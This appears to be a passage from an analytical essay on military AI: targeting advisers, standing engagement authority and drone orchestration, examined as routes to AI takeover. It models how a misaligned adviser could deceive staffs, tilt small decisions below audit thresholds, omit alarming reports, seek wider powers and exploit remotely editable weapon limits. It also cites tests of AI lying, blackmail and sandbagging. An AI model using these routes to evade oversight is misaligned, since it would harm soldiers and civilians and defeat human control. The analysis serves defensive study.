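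So Maven may collect, label, score and rank without a person, but a person selects the target and orders the attack. Analysts can also use language models in Maven to ask about the battlefield in plain English, get proposed courses of action, and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude was the first model used this way in Maven, though a dispute over limits on weapons use has put its future there in doubt.

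The step left to a human can be very small. Palantir gave Janes, a defence publisher, a demonstration in London that included an example of an automated strike. The pilot in the example only had to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile.

Agent Network, which the Department of War (the Pentagon) launched in June 2026, moves more of the earlier work to software. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The department promises that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Its AI office, the CDAO, says the project ranges "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking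 it.

The promise covers selecting and striking targets, but not choosing which developments to raise or when, which the agents do without being asked. Agent Network is therefore already close to the limit of what counts as advisory use. The release also doesn't specify whether an agent may redirect a camera drone to gather missing information, which would be a small act of command.

### Why advice might be harmless at any scale

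Even so, there is a good case that armed forces could put an AI adviser on every desk without giving a misaligned AI any leverage. A person has to act for each attack to happen, so an adviser that tried to misuse the imaginary army's 2,000 drones would have to mislead 20 staffs, then mislead them all again for the next attack.

An adviser also controls no forces between requests, so if a staff switches it off, the crews still control their drones. A staff that switches off an orchestrator running forty drones has to find out what they are doing and take over their missions.

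Finally, a strange recommendation is easy to notice, because somebody has to read it. If an AI adviser proposed striking the army's own headquarters, the army would probably stop using it. Armed forces have withdrawn trust quickly after visible errors. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, and after the second the military effectively took it offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq, as Paul Scharre recounts in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). But having people in the loop did not prevent either shootdown, and the automation had left them with a poor understanding of what the system was doing.

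### Twenty approvals

To estimate how much separate approvals help, suppose a misaligned adviser gives each of the 20 units a target that the army's leaders would never have authorized, disguised as an ordinary one. If each unit independently approves with probability 0.9, the chance that all 20 approve is 0.9^20, or about 0.12.

| Chance that one unit approves | Chance that all 20 approve | Chance that at least one refuses | Average number approving |
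|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | almost 1 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 19.8 |

A seemingly small change in staff behaviour, from 0.9 to 0.99, makes a plan that would probably fail likely to work.

The AI may not need every unit. At an approval probability of 0.9, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least 15 of the 20 approve, which would be enough for many purposes. The 88 per cent chance that somebody refuses then protects the army only if word of the refusal reaches the other units in time. If one refusal stopped everyone, an average of 2.4 units would go ahead, compared with 18 if the officer who refused just moved on to the next item.

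The units may not decide independently, since they may share a map, a doctrine and a training course, and may all consult the same model. If the AI's false picture would convince every staff on nine days out of ten and none on the tenth, each unit would still approve with probability 0.9. But the chance that all 20 approve would also be 0.9, rather than the 0.12 expected if they decided independently, so requiring 20 approvals would provide no more protection than requiring one.

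The figure of 0.9 also depends on the target. It might be right for a lorry that the AI had labelled as a missile carrier in a war zone, but it would be too high for the defence ministry, where one hopes the probability is close to zero. An AI adviser could therefore misuse force most easily far from home, against people its owners already regard as enemies. That would kill people and might widen a war, but it would do little to defeat the forces that still obey the government.

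### How readily people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias is the habit of relying on automation more than its reliability warrants, while algorithm aversion is the habit of rejecting an algorithm that deserves trust. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents tried to identify an aircraft, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some were told that the adviser was highly competent, and others that it was less so.

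People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. How hard the task was and how the adviser was described also affected people's answers.

Soldiers might behave differently, so Kahn and Horowitz repeated the experiment with a colleague at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that 236 of the 529 cadets contacted in May 2025 completed it. The researchers found the cadets less prone to distorted judgement and better calibrated in their trust than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Military education may explain the difference, though the researchers say they cannot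 prove it.

This is only partly encouraging, because the cadets were volunteers who earned a small course bonus for a survey that took a median of 12 minutes. None was at the end of a night shift, and none had worked with the adviser for a year. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. If a misaligned adviser gave excellent, honest advice for twelve months, either because it was waiting or because most of the work didn't affect its goals, it would therefore train its users to approve its recommendations. That could move them from the table's middle row to the bottom one.

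Rejecting a machine's recommendation can also be a mistake. In 1988 the combat system of the US cruiser Vincennes correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot it down. An army that simply rewarded officers for overruling the machine would get more mistakes of this kind. Officers need to be able to tell good recommendations from bad ones, which takes time and other evidence.

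### How long anyone looks

The most widely quoted review time comes from the war in Gaza. In 2024 the magazine +972, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli military relied on Lavender, a system that lists suspected militants. According to later accounts, officers approved its recommendations after about 20 seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, presents these reports alongside the military's denial. The military called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, said it was meant to help human analysts, and rejected the magazine's figures as baseless.

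Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, so the twenty-second figure should be treated as a disputed claim rather than a measurement. They believe the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the officers were applying a policy set by people, and those people were at fault for the errors it allowed.

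The figures from the war in Iran are less disputed, but they measure the pace of strikes. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Terrill gives more than 2,000 for the first 96 hours, about one every three minutes, and Harper reports 13,000 in 38 days, about one every four minutes. These rates don't show how long each target was reviewed, because many teams worked at once and planners may have prepared targets long before the war. At Harper's rate, 100 teams sharing the work equally would each have had about seven hours per target.

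The drop in staff numbers with Maven probably makes the loss of human scrutiny look much larger than it is. CSIS cites an assessment in which an American corps using Maven matched the performance of a famous targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps used about 20 people, while the older cell had more than 2,000. By headcount alone, human attention per target fell to a hundredth of what it was. But the retired colonel who founded Project Maven says that before such tools his people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If the older cell split its time the same way, its analysis equalled the full-time work of about 60 people. If the 20 people with Maven spend all their time on analysis, attention per target has fallen to about a third. This estimate is rough because it applies one officer's remark to a different group.

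Some of the lost 97 per cent was useful, though. Someone who copies a detection from one terminal to another may notice that the date is wrong or that two systems show conflicting information. The older cell had many people who might happen to notice a mistake without being asked to look for one.

The Cove describes an invented but plausible case of a short review. At 2.47 a.m. a commander receives a recommendation from an ally's AI system with a confidence of 0.94. Officers she has never met built the file over sixteen hours. She has ninety seconds to review it, and her lawyer may use thirty of them. She can ask one or two good questions, but she cannot check the sixteen hours of work.

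### What language models do in wargames

Maven's older parts recognise objects and rank weapons. Language models can also suggest what a commander should do, so their judgement matters. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues tested that judgement in simulated crises, with eight copies of the same model governing eight invented countries. They tested five models this way, and all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The models tended to build up arms, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

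Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), setting GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models reasoned about their opponents in sophisticated ways and sometimes signalled intentions they did not mean to carry out. Their better reasoning did not make them more cautious. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of the games, though all-out nuclear attack was rare. No model ever chose to give way, even when it was losing.

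These are good reasons not to let a language model advise on a nuclear crisis without very sceptical readers. But they concern the model's judgement while playing a role. The researchers told each model to act as a state in a contest, and it did so openly, with its moves and stated reasons on record. It might have advised a real president differently. Staff would also have read the advice before anyone acted on it, whereas in the games the model's choices took effect without review.

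The games are much weaker evidence about hidden aims. A model that bluffs an opponent in a game has shown that it can deceive, but it has deceived the party that the rules set it against, whereas a misaligned adviser would have to deceive its own users. If it could do that, it would presumably play a wargame in whatever way kept it in service, so a calm performance could not rule out hidden aims. CNAS points to more direct evidence from tests in which AI systems have lied to users, tried to blackmail them and deliberately underperformed. Scharre wants armed forces to treat this kind of scheming as a new form of insider threat. These tests are artificial too, but the deception in them was aimed at the people in charge.

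### Pushing one decision

An AI adviser with such aims could try to push a single decision. When many people have to agree, each additional person lowers its chance of success, but the decision to go to war may rest with one leader and a few advisers. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, expect existing AI systems to contribute more and more to such decisions through predictions and recommendations, while humans make the final decision. They worry that as language models seem more human, people will credit them with judgement they don't have and defer to them even more than they already defer to computers.

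Erskine and Miller worry that leaders who use these systems will be tempted to give up responsibility for grave choices, but they do not think the systems will escape human control. Whether or not the AI is misaligned, the leader trusts an answer that nobody has checked. If the AI has no aims of its own, a leader who sees the mistake can change course with its help. A misaligned AI might use the war to gain wider powers, but it would need more than good advice to keep them once people realised what it had done.

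A big push is also the interference that people are most likely to catch. Governments argue about wars, and their ministers, generals and allies have their own sources. Journalists and historians ask for years afterwards who recommended what.

### Steering many decisions slightly

An adviser that tilted thousands of small choices in one direction would be harder to catch. Suppose staffs often choose between two equally good targets and normally pick the eastern one half the time. The adviser ranks the eastern one first slightly more often, and the share rises to 52 per cent. Over 100 choices, that adds two eastern picks, which an auditor wouldn't notice because chance alone typically moves the count by about five. The tilt becomes twice the size of the usual chance variation only after about 2,500 choices. At the pace of the Iran campaign, that would take a week even if every target were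 a close call. By then the adviser would have moved about 50 strikes, all to targets that an officer could reasonably approve.

The auditor would also need to know which pattern to look for. A tilt towards the east is easy to test for once someone suspects it, but there are thousands of other possible patterns, and some will look suspicious by chance. A tilt also doesn't prove misalignment. The Cove summarises an argument by the analyst Peter Layton that AI favours what can be counted and targets that are easier. Software with no aims at all could steer a campaign through these biases.

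It isn't obvious what a misaligned AI would gain from biasing its advice. Fifty strikes out of 2,500 will not overthrow a government, and people would still control the weapons. Over months, biased advice might use up a scarce munition or keep reserves far from the capital, but enemy action and accidents would disrupt any such plan. The AI might gain more by biasing advice about its own role. When staff ask whether to automate the assignment of their drones, which supplier to choose or how much human review is enough, each answer could slightly favour expanding the AI's role. Staff would then hand over, through proper procedures, authority the AI did not have as an adviser. Armed forces can guard against this fairly easily by keeping an AI system out of decisions about its own powers.

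### Choosing what commanders see

An adviser can also affect decisions it gives no advice on, by determining what information reaches the screen. The Pentagon is moving more of its information into one place. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. Terrill adds that the Marines now file their situation reports, once compiled by hand, through a Maven application, and that the system processes about six million pages of text a day. Reading that much would take 12,000 people at 500 pages each a day, so most of it will reach a commander only if software selects it.

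The argument that strange requests are visible doesn't apply to omissions, because they involve no request. Researchers who study automation bias distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow a bad recommendation, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Even a tired reviewer can reject a bad target on the list, but she can't object when the system leaves out a report she doesn't know exists.

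The gap can arise without anyone intending it. On 28 February 2026 a strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. NDTV reports that later investigations raised questions about whether outdated intelligence and failures in the targeting process had contributed. It is unclear what part AI played, if any. If the intelligence was out of date, human approval alone was no safeguard, because the people who approved the strike relied on the same record.

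A misaligned adviser could selectively omit information. CNAS warns that AI might feed analysts the information that confirms what they already believe about an enemy. The analysts would feel well informed and see little reason to look further. For a takeover, it would be more serious if the adviser hid something that would alarm its own side, such as another AI system moving drones without orders. The adviser's own F would still be zero, but hiding the first reports would lengthen T because people would take longer to notice that anything was wrong.

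Human staffs have always filtered what generals see, sometimes dishonestly. But in a cell of 2,000 people, each person filters slightly differently, and a sergeant who disagrees with the official picture can phone a friend in another headquarters. A single shared screen has large advantages over a room of disconnected terminals, including that fewer people are misled by outdated printouts. It also removes some of the disagreements that used to help people discover errors. A commander can restore part of this check by keeping a few sources outside the system, such as a scout platoon that reports by voice.

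### Who interprets the evidence

Davidovic argues that agents built on language models make the problem worse than earlier software did. Older systems asked for human input at points programmers had set, while an agent decides for itself when to consult a person. Programmers can write explicit rules for this, but the language model still has to interpret both the rules and the evidence. Suppose a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy", and an intercepted fuel request implies a different number. The agent decides whether the discrepancy is an error or a clue, and the commander sees the result.

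From this Davidovic concludes that agents which combine intelligence or manage a battle leave the human in that part of the kill chain with no effective judgement. She anticipates the objection that a person still makes the final decision, and answers with a comparison. Suppose a police officer gives a prosecutor evidence against a suspect but leaves out a video that proves his alibi, and the prosecutor charges him. The prosecutor made the decision, but an innocent man was charged because of what the officer left out. In her view, a commander who reasons over data that an agent has selected is in the prosecutor's position.

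Davidovic is persuasive about responsibility, but a person whose decision doesn't explain an outcome can still have the power to prevent it. The badly informed prosecutor can decline to bring the case, ask for the missing hours of video, or wait. An adviser that depends on a commander's signature has to keep its recommendations believable, which rules out the ones that would most help it seize power. Davidovic also acknowledges that it is unclear how far militaries have gone with such agents, and that some uses may be compatible with human control. Her argument is a strong reason to doubt that a final signature will catch a deception that began with the evidence, but it is no reason to think that an adviser can use an army as it likes.

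An adviser that remembers past observations and decisions can pursue a plan through its answers more easily than one that starts afresh with each request. In one of Davidovic's examples, an agent raises its threat assessment of a quiet sector because a similar radar pattern preceded an ambush in an earlier engagement. This is useful, and a good human analyst would do the same, but it also means that two requests that look identical to the commander may get different answers for reasons she can't see. Richard and colleagues note that a week after testing, an agent that retains memory is no longer quite the system the testers examined.

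Armed forces may also lose track of how many such agents they have. A defence intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network told Defense One that many Pentagon teams are starting to use agents and that people can build their own (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*). The official was enthusiastic about this but said that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

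### When advice becomes command in practice

No approval rate marks the point at which advice becomes command, because a high rate may only mean that the advice is good. The distinction depends on whether the staff would have refused bad advice. The Cove proposes five questions for a military lawyer to ask before an AI-recommended strike. The first is whether the target is lawful on evidence that the staff holds independently of the AI. Whether the staff has such evidence is a good test of any approval. The captain at the bridges is deciding if she has her own scout's report of the tank, but if everything she knows about it came through the adviser, she can check only whether the adviser's account is consistent.

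It also matters how long the person approving an attack has to decide, and what happens if she doesn't respond. Her approval is a weak check if the window closes before she can ask anyone a question. If the drones launch unless she objects, the AI no longer needs a separate human act for each attack. It is then carrying out attacks under authority she gave in advance, even if the screen labels its role as advisory.

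An army can test whether its staff catch the adviser's errors. In exercises, it could mix deliberately wrong recommendations with the real ones, some with a false label and some with a crucial report missing, and count how many the staff catch at the tempo they expect in war. A unit that catches most of them can use the adviser widely. If it catches almost none, the software is in effect choosing the targets, and commanders should supervise it as they would a system with permission to select targets itself.

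## Standing engagement authority

A commander who grants standing engagement authority makes one decision, when she activates the weapon, and leaves many smaller ones to software. The captain at the bridges authorises her armed drones to attack armoured vehicles on the far bank until five in the morning, then goes to bed without knowing which ones they will attack, if any.

People who argue about "killer robots" usually mean weapons with this authority. The Congressional Research Service notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups want international regulation or a ban on ethical grounds. Much of the objection is that a machine should not decide to kill someone. A takeover depends instead on whether an AI could turn the weapons on the people who deployed them, and standing engagement authority in its ordinary form gives an AI very little chance of doing so.

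### What Directive 3000.09 says

Ashton Carter, then US deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The version known to be in force, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including those on crewed or remotely piloted platforms.

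Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It is semi-autonomous if an operator must first select the individual target or "specific target group". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* quotes the directive's examples of such groups: a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships.

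The captain specified a type of vehicle and a place, but not a particular formation. According to Just Security, a class as broad as "any armored vehicle" may well be too loose to count as a specific target group. If so, her drones are autonomous weapons until five o'clock. But the directive doesn't specify how narrowly an operator must define the group. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation that a scout aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt them one at a time.

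The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service, this does not require a human in the loop. The US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and its surroundings. An officer who carefully considers the target type, area and hours of operation before activating a weapon may therefore have done all that the policy requires.

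This text may soon change, if it hasn't already. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the Secretary of War to issue an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 directive as the rule, and no announcement of a replacement had been found by December. This is weak evidence that no replacement exists. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the law requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about a change within 30 days and explain it, but the press might not report such a notice.

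### A ship's gun and a diving drone

For decades, navies have given standing engagement authority to close-in guns, a warship's last defence against missiles. When the gun's radar detects a fast object heading for the ship, software determines from its speed and course whether it is a threat, and if so the gun fires. A missile flying just above the waves leaves too little time to ask a person for approval. The crew decides when to turn on automatic mode and can turn it off. Directive 3000.09 requires a special review by senior officials for most autonomous weapons, but it exempts supervised systems, such as these guns, that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks.

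A drone with terminal guidance often has less authority than older weapons. Just Security describes early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that carries its own warhead. An operator flew it and chose the target, but the drone could finish the dive by itself if the radio link failed. It was semi-autonomous because a person had already selected the target. The Russian V2U, which appeared in February 2025, seems to be autonomous. According to Ukrainian intelligence, it can find, select and attack a target without an operator.

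Neither a close-in gun nor a V2U drone would be much use to an AI that wanted to govern a country, though people may have excellent reasons to object to the V2U and few to object to the gun. The gun reaches a few kilometres and empties its magazine in well under a minute of continuous fire, and the V2U destroys itself in its only attack.

### Two active units

Suppose the commanders of the imaginary army of 2,000 single-shot drones activate two of its 20 units for a night and give each a strip of enemy-held ground. N, the number of drones that can attack without a further order, is 200. Each has one shot, so F, the number of attacks against the deployers' wishes, cannot exceed 200. Even if every active drone attacked the deployers' forces at once, this would be well short of the 600 attacks needed in the earlier example to disable the forces close enough to respond.

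Its owners would also have to be inside the strips for the AI to attack them. If ten of the army's own armoured cars had crossed the river by mistake, the drones could destroy them, which would be a serious accident. The drones could not attack the headquarters 60 kilometres behind the cars, because it is outside the area and is not an armoured vehicle, and the other 1,800 drones would still be in their crates.

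All of this assumes that the software in the drones has the goal of attacking the army. A program that matches camera images to the shapes of armoured vehicles has no goals. An enemy can fool it with a plywood tank, but it will not behave well on the first night in order to get permission for a second.

A misaligned AI elsewhere in the army might still exploit the drones' simplicity. If it planned road movements, it could send a loyal tank company through the strip at two in the morning, and the drones would attack it, as the captain had instructed. But this would depend mainly on the AI's control over the roads, and the attack would be limited to two strips, one night and 200 shots. The tank company's commander might also ask why she was being routed towards the enemy.

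Standing authority is more useful to human plotters than to an AI. A general who wanted to seize the capital could set the engagement zone around parliament, and the drones would not refuse as soldiers might. An AI that cannot set the zone could not use the drones this way. Forethought's proposed rule against using fully autonomous weapons at home, with narrow exceptions, addresses the danger from human plotters.

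### Scharre on operational risk

Most of what can go wrong with this kind of authority is accidental. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre's 2016 report for CNAS, examines what happens when an autonomous weapon fails, setting aside the legal and moral arguments. Scharre assumes that some will fail, because software has bugs, enemies feed it false signals, and battlefields produce situations that testers didn't anticipate. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly will have accidents that nobody can foresee or entirely prevent.

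Since an army cannot rule out failure, Scharre also wants it to limit how bad a failure could be, which he measures by the damage a system could do before a human intervenes. Suppose a drone with ten shots makes one attack every five minutes, and its software starts to mistake friendly lorries for enemy ones. If an operator must approve each attack and notices the first mistake, the drone makes one wrong attack. If she only monitors it and needs 30 minutes to cut it off, it makes six. If she has lost contact, it can use all ten shots. A unit of 100 drones with the same fault would make 100, 600 or 1,000 wrong attacks. Scharre's worst case is larger still, with many weapons of one type attacking friendly forces at the same time.

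His measure depends on the same quantities as F: the number of weapons, their ammunition and the time before people stop them. Reducing any of these makes both accidents and misuse less harmful. But a faulty weapon's targets depend on the fault, while a takeover requires attacks on the right targets at the right time, and probably more attacks the next day. A permission can therefore carry a serious risk of accidents but almost no risk of takeover.

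A human can't step in until someone notices a problem, and the Pentagon's record on monitoring is patchy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI weapon or tool. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, though Pentagon guidelines from 2021 encourage real-time monitoring. The sample is small, since the Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The office that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

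### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Scharre uses the two friendly aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down during the invasion of Iraq as evidence of how such failures happen. In March 2003, a battery near the Kuwaiti border mistook a British Tornado returning from a mission for a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification signal was not getting through. The crew had very little time to decide. They trusted the classification and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

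Early in April another battery falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile. According to Scharre's later book *Army of None*, an officer ordered the launchers readied without meaning to open fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired. The interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The two shootdowns resulted from a poor rule for classifying missiles, a silent transponder, a false radar track and an order whose effect the officer did not expect. Neither case suggests a hostile aim. The two aircraft had nothing in common that would have given a person or a machine a reason to destroy them, and the Patriots did nothing to prevent the military from restricting them after the second shootdown.

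Chance also explains the number of errors fairly well. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance afterwards and noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties over some 60 Patriot units. This gave the batteries millions of occasions to observe a friendly aircraft. At an error rate of one in a million, three million such occasions would produce three errors on average.

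Both crews accepted a machine's account of what was in the sky because they had no time to get another, and this is the one respect in which the cases bear on takeover. If the software had been able to have goals, it could have pursued them through the labels it gave radar tracks. The Patriot's software could not have goals, but armies could replace software like it with more general software that might.

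### When the answer changes

The following table starts from the two active units and changes one feature at a time.

| Change | Drones that could attack | What they could attack | Leverage for a misaligned AI |
|---|---:|---|---|
| None | 200 | Armour in two strips, for one night | Practically none |
| A general model interprets the target description | 200 | Whatever the model counts as armour in the strips | Slight, unless loyal forces are in the strips |
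| Someone can edit the limits remotely | 200, or 2,000 if edits can activate other units | Anything in range | Large, if an AI can make the edits |
| The permission never expires | 200, rising as commanders activate more units | Armour in the strips, at any later date | Practically none with fixed software |
| All 20 units are active and share one model | 2,000 | Whatever the model accepts in each unit's own strip | Large only if loyal forces are in the strips |

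An army might well want a general-purpose model to interpret the target description. Tanks are easy to disguise, and a commander may care less about tanks than about "vehicles supporting the crossing", which could include fuel lorries and a bus full of engineers. A model that understands language can try to apply that description, which a shape-matching program cannot do. The limit on target type then depends on how the model interprets the description. Military Times reports that Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September that small changes in the input to statistical AI can produce very different outputs, and that people may struggle to reconstruct afterwards why a complex system recommended what it did. If such a model classified a friendly column as hostile, investigators might not be able to tell whether it did so by mistake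 or deliberately.

Even so, the change doesn't give a misaligned model much. It would still be limited to 200 drones, two strips and one night, provided that the drones' own software enforces the area and the hours. It could betray only the soldiers inside the strips. But the army can no longer be sure that nothing in the weapon has goals, so the other limits have to hold against a model that may be looking for a way round them.

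Remote editing weakens the limits. The strip is a set of coordinates, the target type is a list and the deadline is a time on a clock, so anyone who can change these over the network, including an AI, can make the permission cover whatever they want. The number of drones at risk may also be much larger than the number that commanders have activated. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius, a drone that can carry out an entire mission by itself, though the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. If only a setting determines whether a drone needs an operator's decision, then an AI that can change settings can use all 2,000 drones in the example, including the 1,800 for which nobody granted standing authority.

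Commanders have good reason to want remote edits, since a captain may need to shrink the strip immediately if friendly troops are about to enter it. An army could allow this by building drones that accept remote orders to stop, cover a smaller area or finish earlier, but that require a technician to connect a cable before their authority can be expanded. An AI on the network could not then send the drones against the ministry, but it could still gain leverage by disarming them while the enemy was crossing the river.

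A permission that never expires poses little takeover risk as long as the software is fixed. Landmines have had one for over a century, and they have killed people decades after the wars in which they were laid, but they can't seize power. The same would be true of drones with fixed software that watched a strip for years, although accidents would become more likely as the front moved and farmers and friendly units entered the strip. The number of active units can also grow without any officer deciding on the total. If commanders activate two of 20 units each month and never stand any down, all 20 are active by the tenth month, and 2,000 drones have standing permission. A general model would gain more from the extra time than fixed software would, because it could wait for a night when a loyal battalion was in the strip.

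Isolating units from one another gives less protection when they share one model. If the shared program only recognises shapes, a flaw in it could cause the mass failure that Scharre fears, but the attacks would happen wherever the flaw appeared, without a plan. Copies of a general model, however, could reach the same judgment in every strip without communicating. As before, a little over 30 per cent of the 2,000 drones would then be enough to hold off the response. A large army with 1,000 active units would have 100,000 drones in this position. But if the strips are all on enemy ground, most of those drones would have no loyal forces nearby to attack. The danger is greatest where the army uses the same arrangement to defend its own bases and cities, because loyal forces are then in the strips every day.

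The example also treats each drone as a complete weapon with its own software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this is out of date, and that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. On that view, standing authority may belong to a program at headquarters that serves every unit. If so, an army that counts each drone as a separate system will record 20 small local systems when it has one large one.

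### What the companies' terms cover

Since a general model changes the answer, the terms on which AI companies supply such models to armed forces could matter. The best-known dispute over these terms involves Anthropic, whose Claude model the Pentagon was already using in Maven. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* recounts that the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", and that Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which lets the government keep a supplier out of military contracts. He signed the formal determination on 3 March 2026.

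Hegseth relied on two laws, and courts have ruled differently on them. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down the designation under the first law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the rulings are compatible because the first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will tamper with a system, while the second covers "any person" and, according to the majority, requires no ill will.

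Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that seventeen former national security officials supported the request and that the government opposed it on 18 November. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts under the second law.

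The majority's reasons are also relevant to other AI companies. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists the evidence that persuaded them. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, Anthropic had said a possible military operation would breach its terms, and the Pentagon feared people could die if the model refused to cooperate mid-operation. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, but the majority still thought the way Anthropic had trained it could constrain the military. Every company trains its models, and none can guarantee how a model will behave in a new situation. An army that replaces Claude with a competitor's model still depends on a model that might not follow instructions, though perhaps for different reasons.

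OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026 and published part of the wording. The agreement allows all lawful purposes but bars using the company's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. How much this rules out depends on the policy. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment but does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI said the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", and the clause cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023. By OpenAI's account, if the Pentagon later loosened the directive, use of the models would still have to meet the 2023 version. OpenAI also said its models would run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field. This should keep them out of the drones themselves, but software that assigns missions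 to drones can run in a data centre.

The government has made it harder for companies to insist on more. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that this is largely seen as a response to the Anthropic dispute. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. This closes one way for someone outside the army to edit the limits on a weapon. It also means that a company could no longer switch off a misbehaving model, so the army would need its own way to do so. The requirement would not stop an AI from editing the limits if the army itself had connected it to the channel for edits.

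If the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons, Claude would not be allowed to interpret target descriptions without anyone checking. The army would still decide who can edit a strip remotely, when a permission ends and how many units are active, because it makes those decisions when it buys and deploys the drones. Neither Anthropic's objection nor the clause that OpenAI published limits how many drones a model may move around, or for how many months, while a person approves each shot.

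## Persistent tasking of many platforms

The captain at the bridges could approve every shot herself and still let an AI system do most of the running of her unit. An AI system with persistent tasking can affect a whole army this way, even without permission to fire any weapons.

### How an orchestrator works

The captain's goal is to guard both bridges for three weeks. The orchestrator first divides this goal into tasks, such as filming the eastern approach until six o'clock. It then assigns each task to a drone with the right sensor and enough battery. When a drone crashes or a patrol reports tanks, the orchestrator redoes the assignments.

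The Pentagon wants software that can task whole fleets of drones. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes technology that turns a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into action by the machines. According to NextGen Defense, the drones must also combine their data so that the entire fleet can coordinate in real time.

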